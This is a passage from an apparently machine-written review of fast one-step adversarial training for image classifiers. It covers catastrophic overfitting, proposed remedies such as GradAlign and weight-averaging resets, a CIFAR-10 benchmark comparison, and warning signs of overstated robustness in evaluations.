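One-step training took about 12 minutes, and PGD training with the same speed-up techniques took 69. The random start made one-step training a useful defence instead of a complete failure, but PGD training was still more than four points better.

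Tramèr and colleagues had tried something similar on MNIST, but their network was only 18.0% accurate under PGD. Wong and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier version's smaller set of starting points and its step size. They thought random starts helped by training the network on perturbations from the whole permitted cube. A step from the image itself always lands on a corner, as does a step of 16/255 from anywhere in the cube.

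### Catastrophic overfitting

The networks with 0% accuracy had some robustness earlier in training. Wong and colleagues stopped training the first of them early and measured 38.86% accuracy under PGD. They called the later loss of robustness catastrophic overfitting.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed a ResNet-18 through one-step training on CIFAR-10. Around the 23rd epoch (pass through the training set), its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under the gradient-sign step rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD never exceeded 1.05 times the loss under one step, so the linear calculation was almost right for more than 20 epochs before it suddenly failed.

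Andriushchenko and Flammarion rejected Wong and colleagues' explanation of why random starts help. They trained one network with ordinary PGD and another with PGD perturbations forced onto the corners of the cube. The networks' accuracies under attack were 50.48% and 50.64%, respectively, so robust training does not require perturbations from inside the cube.

In their view, a random start helps because it makes the perturbation shorter. For a random start η and step size α, clipping leaves a perturbation with a mean squared size per pixel of

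ε²/3 + α²/2 − α³/(6ε)

With ε = 8/255 and α = 10/255, the square root of this is about 7/255. A shorter perturbation stays closer to the image, where the first-order approximation is better. Training with plain gradient-sign steps of 7/255 and no randomness gave 45.35% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.60% for random starts. This is strong evidence that random starts help by shortening the perturbation. It also suggests that they only postpone the collapse to larger budgets, and networks trained with random starts had 0% accuracy at 10/255.

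To measure how nearly linear the loss is, they defined gradient alignment:

alignment = average of cos(gradient at x, gradient at x + η)

The average is over images x and random points η in the permitted cube. If the gradient is the same everywhere in the cube, the alignment is 1 and the gradient-sign step is the worst perturbation. With one feature, the cosine is 1 if the two slopes have the same sign and −1 if they don't. The example curve therefore has an alignment of 1 before training. After training, the alignment is −0.75, because the slope has the same sign as at the image only within one level of the image. In ResNet-18, alignment fell sharply when the collapse happened.

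Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a term to the training loss that penalizes low gradient alignment. Of the fast methods they compared, only GradAlign avoided the collapse at large perturbation budgets, and its robustness came close to that of training with ten-step PGD.

High alignment means that the one-step attack is informative, not that the model is robust. Logistic regression on the 3s and 7s had perfect alignment but misclassified 99% of the altered digits. Durgule also found similar alignment between successive attack steps in adversarially trained networks whose robust accuracies differed substantially.

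### Preventing the collapse

Later methods mostly change how the training perturbations are generated. *SORA* (2026) sorts these methods by strategy, such as adding randomness or adapting the step size, and describes a 2025 method that sets the step size for each image by how closely its starting noise matches the gradient. According to *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026), N-FGSM prevents the collapse by starting from stronger noise and leaving out the clipping. LIET (2025) removes information about the label during training.

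*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares catastrophic overfitting to a backdoor, a hidden response that a network gives to a particular trigger pattern. On this account, the one-step perturbation becomes the trigger, much as in label leaking. The paper proposes restraining unusually large weights as a remedy.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the weights every few batches to track the collapse, which took only 75 batches, a small part of one epoch. In one interval of 100 batches, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The one-step and PGD directions diverged over the preceding 200 to 300 batches. This was the only warning, and it was too brief to show up in measurements taken once per epoch.

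A network using a running average of the weights stayed robust throughout training. Pan moved step by step from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones, recomputing the training attack at each step. The training loss changed by at most 7.5%, but the network lost 69% to 77% of its robustness. Pan concludes that the weights drift in a direction that hardly affects the training loss, so training can't correct the drift. The small change in loss may be partly due to the training targets, which gave some probability to wrong classes and so kept the loss fairly high even for correct answers.

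The remedy is to reset the weights to their running average whenever validation accuracy under PGD drops more than 8 points below its best value. Pan combined this with a training loss that penalises differences between the network's scores for clean and altered images. On CIFAR-10, two of four runs collapsed without the resets and none did with them.

Pan acknowledges that four runs are too few to rule out a true collapse rate as high as 53%. The timing of the reset also matters. With a threshold of 10 points instead of 8, a reset came one epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated, and the run ended with a robust accuracy of 7.94%. Resetting doesn't rescue plain one-step training, because the average drifts there too.

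### Robust accuracy on standard benchmarks

Published defences are hard to compare because they use different networks, training times and data. For *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) therefore trained more than twenty methods with the same settings, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255 and no extra images. They ran each method three times, and the table gives the average accuracies for seven of the methods.

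| Training method | Clean | 50-step PGD | AutoAttack | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step from the image | 69.2% | 42.5% | 37.3% | 33 min |
| One step from a random point | 77.7% | 48.3% | 43.1% | 32 min |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 53.1% | 47.8% | 32 min |
| GradAlign | 79.4% | 52.9% | 48.0% | 94 min |
| LIET | 80.7% | 56.0% | 50.0% | 43 min |
| SSAT, another one-step method | 84.8% | 51.5% | 38.3% | 35 min |
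| PGD with averaged weights | 82.4% | 54.2% | 50.5% | 117 min |

Plain one-step training scores above zero because Pan and Yao kept the version of each network that did best under PGD on validation images, and that version can predate a collapse. The best one-step methods now nearly match PGD training in less than half the time. Pan's method with resets reaches 50.45% under AutoAttack, which differs from PGD training by no more than the variation between runs.

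All the accuracies are much lower on harder tasks. Pan's method reaches 27.15% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and 20.47% on Tiny-ImageNet, which has two hundred. PGD training with averaged weights reaches 26.90% and 19.77%.

These figures are for a small network trained without extra data, and the CIFAR-10 results are well below the 75.28% in Bunzel's comparison. Pan and Yao caution that leading models increasingly train on hundreds of millions of generated images. At that scale, the training data may resemble the test images closely enough to inflate the results.

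PGD can also overestimate robustness. SSAT's accuracy is 13 points lower under AutoAttack than under 50-step PGD. Another method, ELLE, averages 32.46% under AutoAttack, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points over its three runs. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would produce these figures. By the same arithmetic, the run near 3% would still have had an accuracy of about 37% under 50-step PGD.

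### How evaluators use the one-step attack

In *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, Johnson and Rim (2026) write that training on the worst perturbation an iterated attack can find is still the standard for judging new defences. They test with AutoAttack, which reliably outperformed their own PGD attack even when PGD ran for thousands of iterations. Durgule counts an image as robust only if PGD fails from every random starting point tried. Pan and Yao don't report accuracy under the gradient-sign step.

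The one-step attack remains useful for comparison with stronger attacks. Pan counts a run as collapsed if accuracy under ten-step PGD drops by more than 30 points in an epoch and then stays below 10% for three epochs, while accuracy under the one-step attack remains above 30%. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) instead compares how much the gradient-sign step and PGD raise the loss. The increases were similar early in one-step training, but a large gap opened later as the network began to mask its gradient.

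Several other comparisons can expose a misleading result:

| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy is higher under attack than on clean images | Leaving the image alone is a permitted attack | 88.7% against 76.6%, Kurakin and colleagues |
| One step causes more errors than many | Later steps should be able to improve on the first | One gradient step after a random one beat two gradient steps, Tramèr and colleagues |
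| Random search beats the gradient | The gradient should point to a better direction than chance | On the example curve, 29% of random points change the label, but the gradient-sign step doesn't |
| Images made for another network cause more errors | The network's own gradient should be the better guide | 36.3% against 26.6%, Tramèr and colleagues |
| Accuracy rises with the budget | A larger budget permits every smaller change | 73.5% at 2 levels and 74.5% at 8, Kurakin and colleagues |
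| More steps cause a sharp fall in accuracy | The shorter attack had not finished | 86% under three PGD steps on a network that ten steps defeat, Pan |

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) gives the same reason for distrusting a network on which random guessing works better than a gradient attack. An iterated attack can also do worse than a single step simply because its steps are too small or too few to reach the edge of the permitted region. An evaluator should rule this out before attributing the result to the network.

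An attacker with a budget above half the pixel range can turn every image the same uniform grey. No classifier can then do better than always guessing the most common class. Mądry and colleagues use this argument against an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7 after testing only with the gradient-sign step.

Passing these checks on validation images does not guarantee robustness on test images. In one of Pan's runs, accuracy under ten-step PGD stayed high on the validation images while robustness on the test images disappeared. Pan knows of no validation measurement that would have detected this failure.
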